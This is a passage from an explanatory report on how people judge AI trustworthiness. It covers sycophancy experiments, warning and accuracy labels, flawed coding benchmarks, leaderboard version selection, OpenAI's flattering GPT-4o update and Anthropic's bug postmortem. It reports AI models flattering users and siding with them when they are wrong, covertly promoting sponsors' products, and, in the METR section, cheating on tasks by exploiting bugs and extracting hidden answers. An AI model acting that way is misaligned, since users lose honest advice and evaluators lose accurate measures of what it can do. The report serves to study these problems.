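In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. One email complained about the wrong pair of headphones, and the other about noisy neighbours. All four groups improved their drafts slightly, by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Another AI model marked the emails and may have missed some differences. If it had not, nobody could have worked out which persona gave more honest feedback by comparing the finished emails. The task was also fairly easy.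 Naveed and Fain cite an experiment with a more difficult, technical task, in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions.

### Trust in a model that takes the user's side

People may find sycophancy more tempting when they ask about their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

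The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as one of the posters and read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. In both, people gave the sycophantic replies higher ratings:

| Increase with the sycophantic model | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
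|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the model's ability and reliability | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in the model's morals and integrity | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% | 13% |

The sycophantic model also made people surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

The second experiment is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants had probably done nothing very wrong and had good reason to distrust a model that condemned them, which may explain part of the gap. This problem is smaller in the first experiment, where the less flattering reply matched the Reddit forum's vote, although such votes can be mistaken too.

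Cheng and colleagues found that many participants described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or free from bias, and that people who used the critical model described it that way about as often. This suggests that people could not tell which kind of model they were using. A person who asks for an outside opinion on a quarrel hears only one answer. If she is told that she acted reasonably, the answer could come from a fair judge who agrees with her or from a flatterer.

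Users may trust a model more when it agrees with them, even if it is not adapting to them. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the side the model argued. Participants found it more trustworthy and more competent when it shared their opinion. A model arguing for space exploration could therefore seem more competent to a supporter than to an opponent, although its ability was the same.

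### When flattery lowers trust

Other evidence shows that flattery can backfire. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separated praising users from shifting towards their opinions, two habits that usually occur together in sycophantic models. In the study, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Two versions praised the user and two kept a neutral tone. In each pair, one argued for whatever the user thought and the other always gave both sides.

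Users rated a chatbot that praised them as less authentic when it also adopted their opinion (3.55 on a seven-point scale) than when it gave both sides (4.03). When the chatbot's tone was neutral, they rated it as more authentic if it adopted their opinion (4.09) than if it gave both sides (3.71). Higher authenticity ratings went with higher trust, so agreement combined with praise tended to lower trust, while agreement in a neutral tone tended to raise it.

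The effects were small, and the combination of praise and agreement explained only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. People also barely noticed the differences between the chatbots, although the researchers had made them as large as they could. When people rated how far a chatbot changed its opinions to match the user's, the chatbots that did this scored 4.58 and the balanced ones 4.01. Ratings of warmth and praise were even closer, at 4.97 for the praising chatbots and 4.81 for the neutral ones.

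If these results hold up, users who dislike flattery may be judging trustworthiness by the wrong sign. A developer could respond to complaints by removing a chatbot's compliments but leaving its tendency to agree with users. Users might then trust the chatbot more, even though its answers would still change with their opinions. Sun and Wang warn that a neutral tone combined with agreement could lead people to trust models more than their abilities justify.

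Some users judge a chatbot by more than its tone. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users recognised flattery from stock phrases, such as praise for an excellent question at the start of every reply. Others tested the chatbot. One person planning a business with ChatGPT deliberately gave it weak ideas, and it supported them all. Other users put the same request to a rival chatbot, or noticed that ChatGPT contradicted itself when they reworded a question.

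These posts show that some people notice sycophancy, but not how many. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, and people who had noticed nothing had no reason to post. The researchers also could not check whether the users were right. A chatbot that contradicts itself about car repairs may be sycophantic, or it may just be unreliable.

### Right advice for the wrong reasons

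In most of these experiments, each person used only one version of a model, so nobody could compare an honest chatbot with a dishonest one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in Britain and the United States compared three AI advisers side by side. The results suggest that people don't simply choose the adviser that agrees with them.

Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. The researchers assumed that someone who valued kindness above achievement would favour the party. One adviser recommended the party because it would show the friend that she cared. A second recommended it because it would be good for her reputation. The third recommended staying at home, saying that a lasting friendship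 does not require her to overstretch herself.

Participants most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. This may be because people who ask for advice want to hear an alternative, provided that it addresses what they care about. The questionnaire also may not always have predicted what participants wanted to do, since someone who values kindness may still prefer to stay at home.

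The difference between 31% and 29% was not statistically significant, so when two advisers recommended the favoured decision, participants showed no clear preference for the one that shared their reasons. This matters for trust because an adviser's reasons help predict what it will recommend next time. For example, an adviser that tells someone to go to a party because it will help her reputation may later tell her to drop a friend who harms it. However, the "wrong" reasons were only reasons that did not match the participant's values. The experiment does not show whether people would notice false reasons, because none of the advisers was inaccurate or dishonest.

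Park and colleagues also asked participants which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf. They were sensibly more cautious about AI in general when they would have less control, but they were no better at telling the advisers apart. Those who did let an adviser act for them divided their choices almost evenly between the three.

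### Which differences show in use

Across these experiments, users reacted most clearly to how a model treated them. They noticed when it disagreed with them or corrected them bluntly, and some noticed when it praised them too much. They were much worse at noticing what it had played down or left out, and they rarely guessed that it was working for someone else. The differences they noticed were mostly poor guides to honesty, because an honest model sometimes has to disagree and a dishonest one can easily be polite.

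Users' ability to notice a difference also depends on what they ask and reveal. Naveed and Fain's four personas were almost equally accurate on neutral questions, so users who asked nothing else could not have told them apart. Those users would also have had less need to, because a model can defer to a user's opinion only if the user reveals it.

A user could test how a chatbot responds to pressure, as some of the Reddit users did. Suppose she asks questions to which she already knows the answers, and each time argues for a wrong one. If her questions are like those in the benchmark, the objective persona will end up with a wrong answer about 18% of the time, the baseline 40% and the hard-sycophantic persona 91%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, she would need about six questions with each model to tell the objective persona from the hard-sycophantic one, and about 65 to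 tell the objective persona from the baseline. A deliberate test can therefore identify an extremely sycophantic chatbot in one sitting, but few people would have the patience to distinguish an ordinary chatbot from a more honest one.

No such test works for hidden promotion, because a sponsored recommendation need not be wrong. If a pharmacy chain's chatbot suggests the chain's own painkiller, the tablets may be suitable, and the customer cannot know what the chatbot would have suggested without its instructions. A second chatbot would help only if it had no sponsor. Someone with records of thousands of conversations could see that one brand came up suspiciously often, but customers see only their own conversations. Salvi and colleagues therefore propose independent audits of system prompts and model behavior, and rules that separate recommending products from selling them.

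## Experiments in which people are shown training data or quality labels

People learn little about a chatbot's honesty from a few minutes of using it. They might judge it better if they knew more about how its developer had trained and tested it, provided they understood the information. Some researchers have tested this by showing people part of a system's training data, and others by keeping the data hidden and giving the system a label, such as an accuracy score, a certificate or a warning.

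### Patterns in training images

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether people without technical training can recognise data that will produce a biased system. In three online experiments, 769 participants saw a prototype that was said to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, along with some of the photographs it had supposedly learned from. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy ones were Black. A system trained on such pictures may treat skin colour as a sign of mood and classify a smiling Black person as sad.

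Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias, including when every face in the training data was white. In a conference paper on the same question, Chen reported that people judged a set of happy white and unhappy Black faces to be just as biased as a racially balanced set (Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024) quotes her summary). This comparison is more informative than the number of people who noticed nothing, because it suggests that the skewed pictures made people no more suspicious than the balanced ones.

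The last of the three experiments had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Each saw one of five sets of faces: all white, all Black, happy white and unhappy Black, happy Black and unhappy white, or a balanced mixture. Black participants were more likely than white participants to notice bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People may therefore notice a flaw that would harm their own group but miss it when it would harm others.

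Participants mostly recognised bias from the system's results. If it classified white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly, they called it biased and, according to Chen, ignored the training data. Judging by results is sensible when errors are frequent and easy to see, but it would not help with a fault that appears once in a thousand answers, where information about training could be most useful.

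### Tidy data and diverse data

People easily notice some faults in training data. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a similar prototype and a sample of its training photographs, each tagged with an emotion. Half of the participants saw only correct tags, and the other half saw a sample in which 50% of the tags were wrong, with some smiling faces tagged "sad". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of the correct tags at 6.10 and the mixed tags at 1.77.

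Participants probably did so much better with the tags because a wrong tag is visible in a single photograph. To spot the racial pattern, people have to compare many photographs and then work out what a computer would learn from them.

Chen and Sundar then showed two-thirds of the participants how the system classified two white and two Black faces. The unbiased version got all four right, and the biased version got both Black faces wrong. People who saw the biased results rated the system as less competent, even when they found its training data credible. Among people who had seen unbiased results, those who found the training data most credible rated the system's competence at about 5.75 out of 7, and those who found it least credible at about 4.61. Among people who had seen biased results, the ratings were 3.66 and 3.53.

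Credible data did make people more willing to act on the system's judgement, by 1.4 to 1.8 points on the seven-point scale, even when they had seen biased results. These findings seem to conflict, but the competence scale contained only negatively worded statements, so it may have measured distrust rather than trust. If trust and distrust are separate attitudes, as Scharowski and colleagues argue, a person can be suspicious of a system and still be more willing to use it because its training photographs looked credible.

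*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), also by Chen and Sundar, tested a different cue with 597 people. Some participants learned that the training images, or the people who tagged them, were racially diverse. This led them to expect the system to be fairer, and people with higher expectations trusted the system more.

The cue may also have partly hidden biased performance. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Sundar say Chen's earlier work on diversity cues showed that people who expected a system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing biased results. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the cue raises trust. Diverse data can make a system fairer, so the cue is somewhat informative, but the developer of a biased system can display it too.

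The same experiment found that a cue can make people trust a good system less. Some versions of the prototype invited users to give feedback on its results. When the system was unbiased, the invitation lowered people's intention to use it again, particularly among white participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful (Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*). A developer that asks for feedback to find its mistakes could therefore lose users.

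All of these experiments used simple pictures of faces. A chatbot's training data contains far more text than anyone could read, so a user could see only a sample, which the developer would normally choose. A summary might work better, because users would not have to find patterns in the data themselves. Chen and Sundar cite earlier research by Anik and Bunt in which information about the demographics of the training data helped users identify bias.

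### A market with good and poor AI systems

An accuracy label is easier to interpret than training data because it describes how well the system works. *When Life Gives You AI* tested whether such labels help people choose in a market where good and poor systems look alike, as in Akerlof's theory of lemons.

The 330 participants did three tasks of ten rounds each. The tasks were to decide whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round, participants could answer themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, for each correct answer, and learned after every round whether the answer was right.

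Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Each participant's pool always contained the same number of poor systems, either three, six or nine. The researchers did not tell participants this number. They also replaced the pool after every round, so nobody could find a good system and keep using it.

There were three levels of disclosure. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they could also see each system's accuracy score on an earlier test, which was either high (about 90%) or low (about 65%). All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the poor ones, despite having learned from bad data. With full disclosure, participants could also see the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify every poor system.

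Suppose six of the ten systems are poor. A system picked at random has a 40% chance of being good. All four good systems have a high score, and so do two of the six poor ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a high score is good is therefore

0.4 × 1 / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 67%

To see whether delegating pays, compare it with answering alone. A good system earns 0.9 × 30 = 27 coins per round on average, and a poor one earns 0.15 × 30 = 4.5. From earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which would earn them 16.5 coins. The expected gain from delegating is then

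- without labels: 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 − 16.5 = −3 coins
- choosing a system with a high score: 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 − 16.5 = +3 coins

The label thus turns delegation from a losing bet into a winning one, although a third of the systems with high scores are poor.

The same calculation for the other pools shows how much the value of a label depends on the market:

| Poor systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a high-scoring system |
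|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 23% | 34% |

A person who is right 55% of the time should always delegate when three systems are poor, with or without labels. When nine are poor, even a high-scoring system is probably poor, so she should answer for herself unless she has full disclosure.

### How people used the labels

Without disclosure, participants learned very little. They delegated somewhat less when more systems were poor, but their choices changed only slightly over the 30 rounds. Their estimates of the number of poor systems also hardly improved. They overestimated the number when three systems were poor and underestimated it when six or nine were.

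Participants who saw labels with accuracy scores were much less likely to delegate to a poor system, however many poor systems were in the pool. When three systems were poor, they earned 36 more coins per ten-round task than people without labels, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers. The gain was 24 coins when six were poor, and 8 coins when nine were poor, which was not statistically significant.

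Some of this decline was unavoidable, because a high score is weaker evidence of quality when most high-scoring systems are poor. *When Life Gives You AI* also suggests that people used the labels less efficiently in the worst pool, perhaps because there was more ambiguous information. Participants had to move the cursor over a system to see its score, and they checked more systems when nine were poor.

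The labels did not help people decide whether to use AI at all, since people delegated about as often with labels as without them. Across both groups, they delegated roughly 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Many people therefore turned down good help when only three systems were poor and accepted bad help when nine were.

Full disclosure did not solve this problem. The researchers tested it only with nine poor systems, which participants almost always avoided, earning about 91 coins more per task than people with no disclosure. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from always delegating. They may have overestimated their own ability, wanted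 to stay in control or still distrusted AI. This group had only 30 people, compared with 50 in each of the others, so the exact delegation rate is uncertain.

Labels on real products would probably help less. In the experiment, every accuracy score was true, and the share of poor systems with a high score was fixed. That share would rise if developers learned to do well on the test without improving their systems. With six poor systems, if two-thirds had high scores instead of one-third, a high-scoring system would have only a 50% chance of being good. Delegating to it would lose 0.75 coins per round on average, so even someone who used the labels perfectly would do better alone.

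Unlike the woman asking about her painkiller, participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right. The labels covered only accuracy, so a shopping chatbot that favours its sponsors could truthfully display an excellent score.

### Certificates and mathematical proofs

With a certificate, users don't have to interpret a score, but they have to trust whoever issued it. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest it. Depending on the group, the adviser was a computer program described without any information about its quality, a program that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, a program with a mathematical proof that it would respect the participant's preferences, or a certified human.

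The proof is a much stronger guarantee than an ordinary test. A test can cover only a limited number of cases, but formal verification examines every possible input at once. In Tausch and colleagues' example, the property to prove is

for every customer x: if x is averse to risk, then f(x) is a low-risk portfolio

where f(x) is the program's recommendation for that customer. A solver, which is a specialised piece of software, searches for a customer who would make the statement false. It either finds one, which shows the programmers what to correct, or establishes that none exists. Even then, the proof covers only this property, so the portfolio could be low-risk and still perform badly. Such proofs are also difficult and take a lot of computing power.

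Neither the certificate nor the proof had much effect on people's trust. The main exception was how well people felt they understood the adviser. People with the verified program seemed to invest somewhat more, but this difference was only descriptive.

Tausch and colleagues then told participants whether their investment had succeeded or failed, which changed their trust substantially. One investment is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, because the result can depend on luck. Yet participants gave this single result more weight than a proof covering every possible customer. They may have had good reason to doubt the proof, though, since they could not check it and knew nothing about who had checked it.

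Earlier results on certificates are mixed. Scharowski and colleagues found in 2023 that certification labels increased trust in AI, while Wischnewski and colleagues found no effect in 2024. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, discusses this conflict. One possible explanation is that a label raises trust only in systems people do not already trust much. If so, certificates would have the least effect on the most popular chatbots.

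People also say certificates matter more to them than their behaviour in experiments suggests. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which around 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. An investor may want certification without knowing what a particular certificate covers. The Arthur W. Page Center's *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI* reports that job applicants largely doubted that AI could reduce unconscious bias in hiring, even when a third party had audited the employer's use of it.

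In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before answering questions about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made people think the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent, but did not significantly change their judgement of specific scenarios.

Most of these studies tested whether a label raises trust. To find out whether it also helps people tell good systems from bad ones, researchers have to test it on both, as the market experiment did. A certificate that made people trust every system more would not help them choose, so Scharowski and colleagues' result is not necessarily good news, nor is Wischnewski and colleagues' result necessarily bad news.

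### Warnings about flattery

A label can also describe a model's habits instead of its accuracy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about sycophancy with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real personal conflict. The model had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

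One group saw no label. Another saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI and not human. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth group saw this warning and another sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. People still felt just as understood and cared for.

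The warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise and make amends. The estimates for people's belief that they were right moved slightly in the desired direction, and the data are compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit on that measure.

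Many readers also saw the "Sponsored" labels on books without changing their choice. In both cases, people learned something true about the chatbot's aims but made little use of it. One reason may be that a general warning does not tell the user what to do with a particular answer. If she reads that a chatbot may agree with her when she is wrong, she still has to work out whether she is wrong this time. She may also assume that flattery only works on other people.

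Labels on specific claims seem to work better. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which fact-checkers' warnings made people less likely to believe and share false content. Such a warning identifies the doubtful claim, so readers don't have to apply a general rule to their own case. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a note beside the painkiller advice saying that it conflicts with the official medicine leaflet. A person or another program would have to check each answer.

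Ibrahim and colleagues used the same sycophantic model in every group, so the experiment does not show how the warnings would affect trust in a more honest model. A law requiring the same warning on every chatbot might make some users more careful, but it would not help them choose between chatbots. The researchers see improving the models as another way to reduce the harm. For example, a chatbot could offer several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions before taking a side.

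### What lay people can use

Several groups want AI products to carry labels like the nutrition labels on food. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes earlier designs, including AI Nutrition Facts, which covers things such as the type of model, how the service uses and keeps data, and whether humans oversee it. These facts may help someone worried about privacy, but they are little help in judging whether the answers are right.

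How information is presented also matters. *Impact Assessment Card* mentions research in which flow charts and terms explained in context improved people's understanding. It also describes a study in which Bracamonte and colleagues tested short and long model cards, which summarise a model's purpose and performance, on people who were not experts. Research has linked a card's length both to how well people understand an AI system and to how trustworthy they think it is. Without a standard format, developers could choose whichever length makes their model seem more trustworthy.

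*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes a label that summarises a model's effects on people and links to the underlying measurements and conversations. Most users would never follow the links, but journalists, consumer groups and competitors could, which would make it harder to publish a false summary.

The experiments suggest that lay people can use a short, true statement of how well a system performs, particularly if they see it while choosing. In the market experiment, a single imperfect score led them to avoid many poor systems. They did much worse when they had to infer a system's behaviour from its training data. A general warning about sycophancy lowered their trust without reliably changing what they took from the conversation.

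*When Life Gives You AI* cites research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to prefer restaurants with better grades. Diners can use these grades without knowing how the kitchen stores its meat. But public report cards for hospitals and doctors also led some providers to select their patients. A chatbot developer could similarly have its model refuse difficult medical questions, which would lower its published error rate without improving any of its answers.

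A useful label for the woman with high blood pressure would therefore show how often the chatbot is wrong and how often it refuses to answer. Since participants in the market experiment often misjudged whether to use AI at all, the label should also compare the chatbot with her alternatives. If two chatbots miss 4% and 8% of dangerous drug interactions and a pharmacist misses 1%, a label that compares only the chatbots would lead her to the better chatbot when she should call the pharmacist.

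## Test scores, silent changes and incidents in released models

Released chatbots carry no label of this kind. For most of them, the closest substitute is a published test score, though a careful user can also follow the news about updates, faults and incidents. The public record of 2025 and 2026 shows how much she would have learned from these sources, and how late.

### Two scores for one model on one day

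OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, in September 2026. On the day the release began, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, published two sets of scores for the model. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The two harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model retains. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

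OpenAI had complained about the difference two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with these two features switched on. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

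The two headline scores also come from different settings for "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, someone could truthfully report any score from 17.5% to 62.7% for the same model. With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and Astra scored higher with no reasoning than it did with the most reasoning in the Standard harness.

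Both headline scores are correct. The Standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface, but the adapter score is probably a better guide to what OpenAI's customers get, since the company uses both features in ChatGPT.

The public mostly heard a mixture of the two. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was a Standard score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness alone, the score still rose greatly, from 7.8% to 62.7%, but readers had to know what a harness is to find this pair of scores. Neither score is much evidence of how well a model gives medical advice, because the test covers only small games with fixed rules.

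### Three answers to how capable a model is

Sometimes a score depends on what the testers count as success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR arrived at three very different figures, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated:

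| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

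A model's success rate can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers drop the five tasks where it cheated, the rate is 60%, but it is based on only five attempts.

The news site The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the figure without cheating extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

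For someone deciding whether to trust the model, the cheating matters more than the time horizon. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. An honest model that failed the tasks this one cheated on would also have received 11.3 hours, so a user couldn't distinguish the two by that figure. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

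### Faults in the tests themselves

A test can also grade answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, has 500 problems taken from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for. About 82 problems were therefore faulty, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and the remaining 362 have not been audited.

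Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original solutions or descriptions, in some cases word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the test, about the same as the six-percentage-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months. A customer who chose a model for its slightly higher score may have chosen the one that had memorized more of the answers.

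OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the test's 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. A model can pass some of these because their tests are so weak that they accept an incomplete solution.

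Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An attentive user had no such warning in February, when a leading developer was advising people to rely on the test. Outsiders could in principle have found these faults because the tasks are public, but they can't do this for a private test whose results appear in a system card.

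### Choosing which version to rank

Public rankings seem to avoid these problems by letting people judge. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking, visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time, and a model with an 11-point lead about 52%.

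*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before release and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many scores favours versions that scored well by luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

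LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the paper's estimate of a 100-point gain came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes come in. It also says that any company may test several versions, under rules it has published since March 2024. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

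LMArena is right that new votes remove the effect of luck, but a company that tests several versions can still find the one voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good ranking should help people find the best model. But voters may prefer a chatbot for its manner, as participants did in the experiments on sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison also objects that the unpublished scores would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing.

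The version of a model that ranks highly on a leaderboard may not be the one people can use. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, and users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. A likely reason, reported in the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Users were right that something was wrong, but they could not have identified the cause just by using the model.

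### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three kinds of evidence the company had before the release. Results from automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who compared the update with the existing version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and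 style. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The public then judged the update differently from the users in the trial. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports complaints that the updated model was obsequious. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025) wrote about the prompt change before OpenAI fully explained it.

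The two verdicts may differ because they measured different things. A thumbs-up or a preference between two versions mostly records whether a reply was pleasant. People who used the update for several days could see it praise one bad idea after another. There were also far more of them, so even a small share objecting would have produced many complaints.

Users could not have worked out the cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Outsiders also did not know about the testers' doubts until OpenAI published them.

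This is the clearest case of ordinary users recognising an untrustworthy model, and they did so within a few days. But the change was sudden and extreme, and many of them remembered the earlier version. If the model had always been moderately sycophantic, they would have had nothing to compare it with.

### Answers that got worse

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) acknowledges that they were right, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August.

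Anthropic found three bugs. From 5 August, one sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline in Claude's answers, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

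The first bug shows why the complaints were so confusing. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If these had been spread evenly, a person who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one bad answer. But once the system had sent one of a person's requests to the wrong server, it tended to send their next requests there too, so a few people received many bad answers while most saw nothing wrong. The share of affected requests rose after a routine change on 29 August and reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

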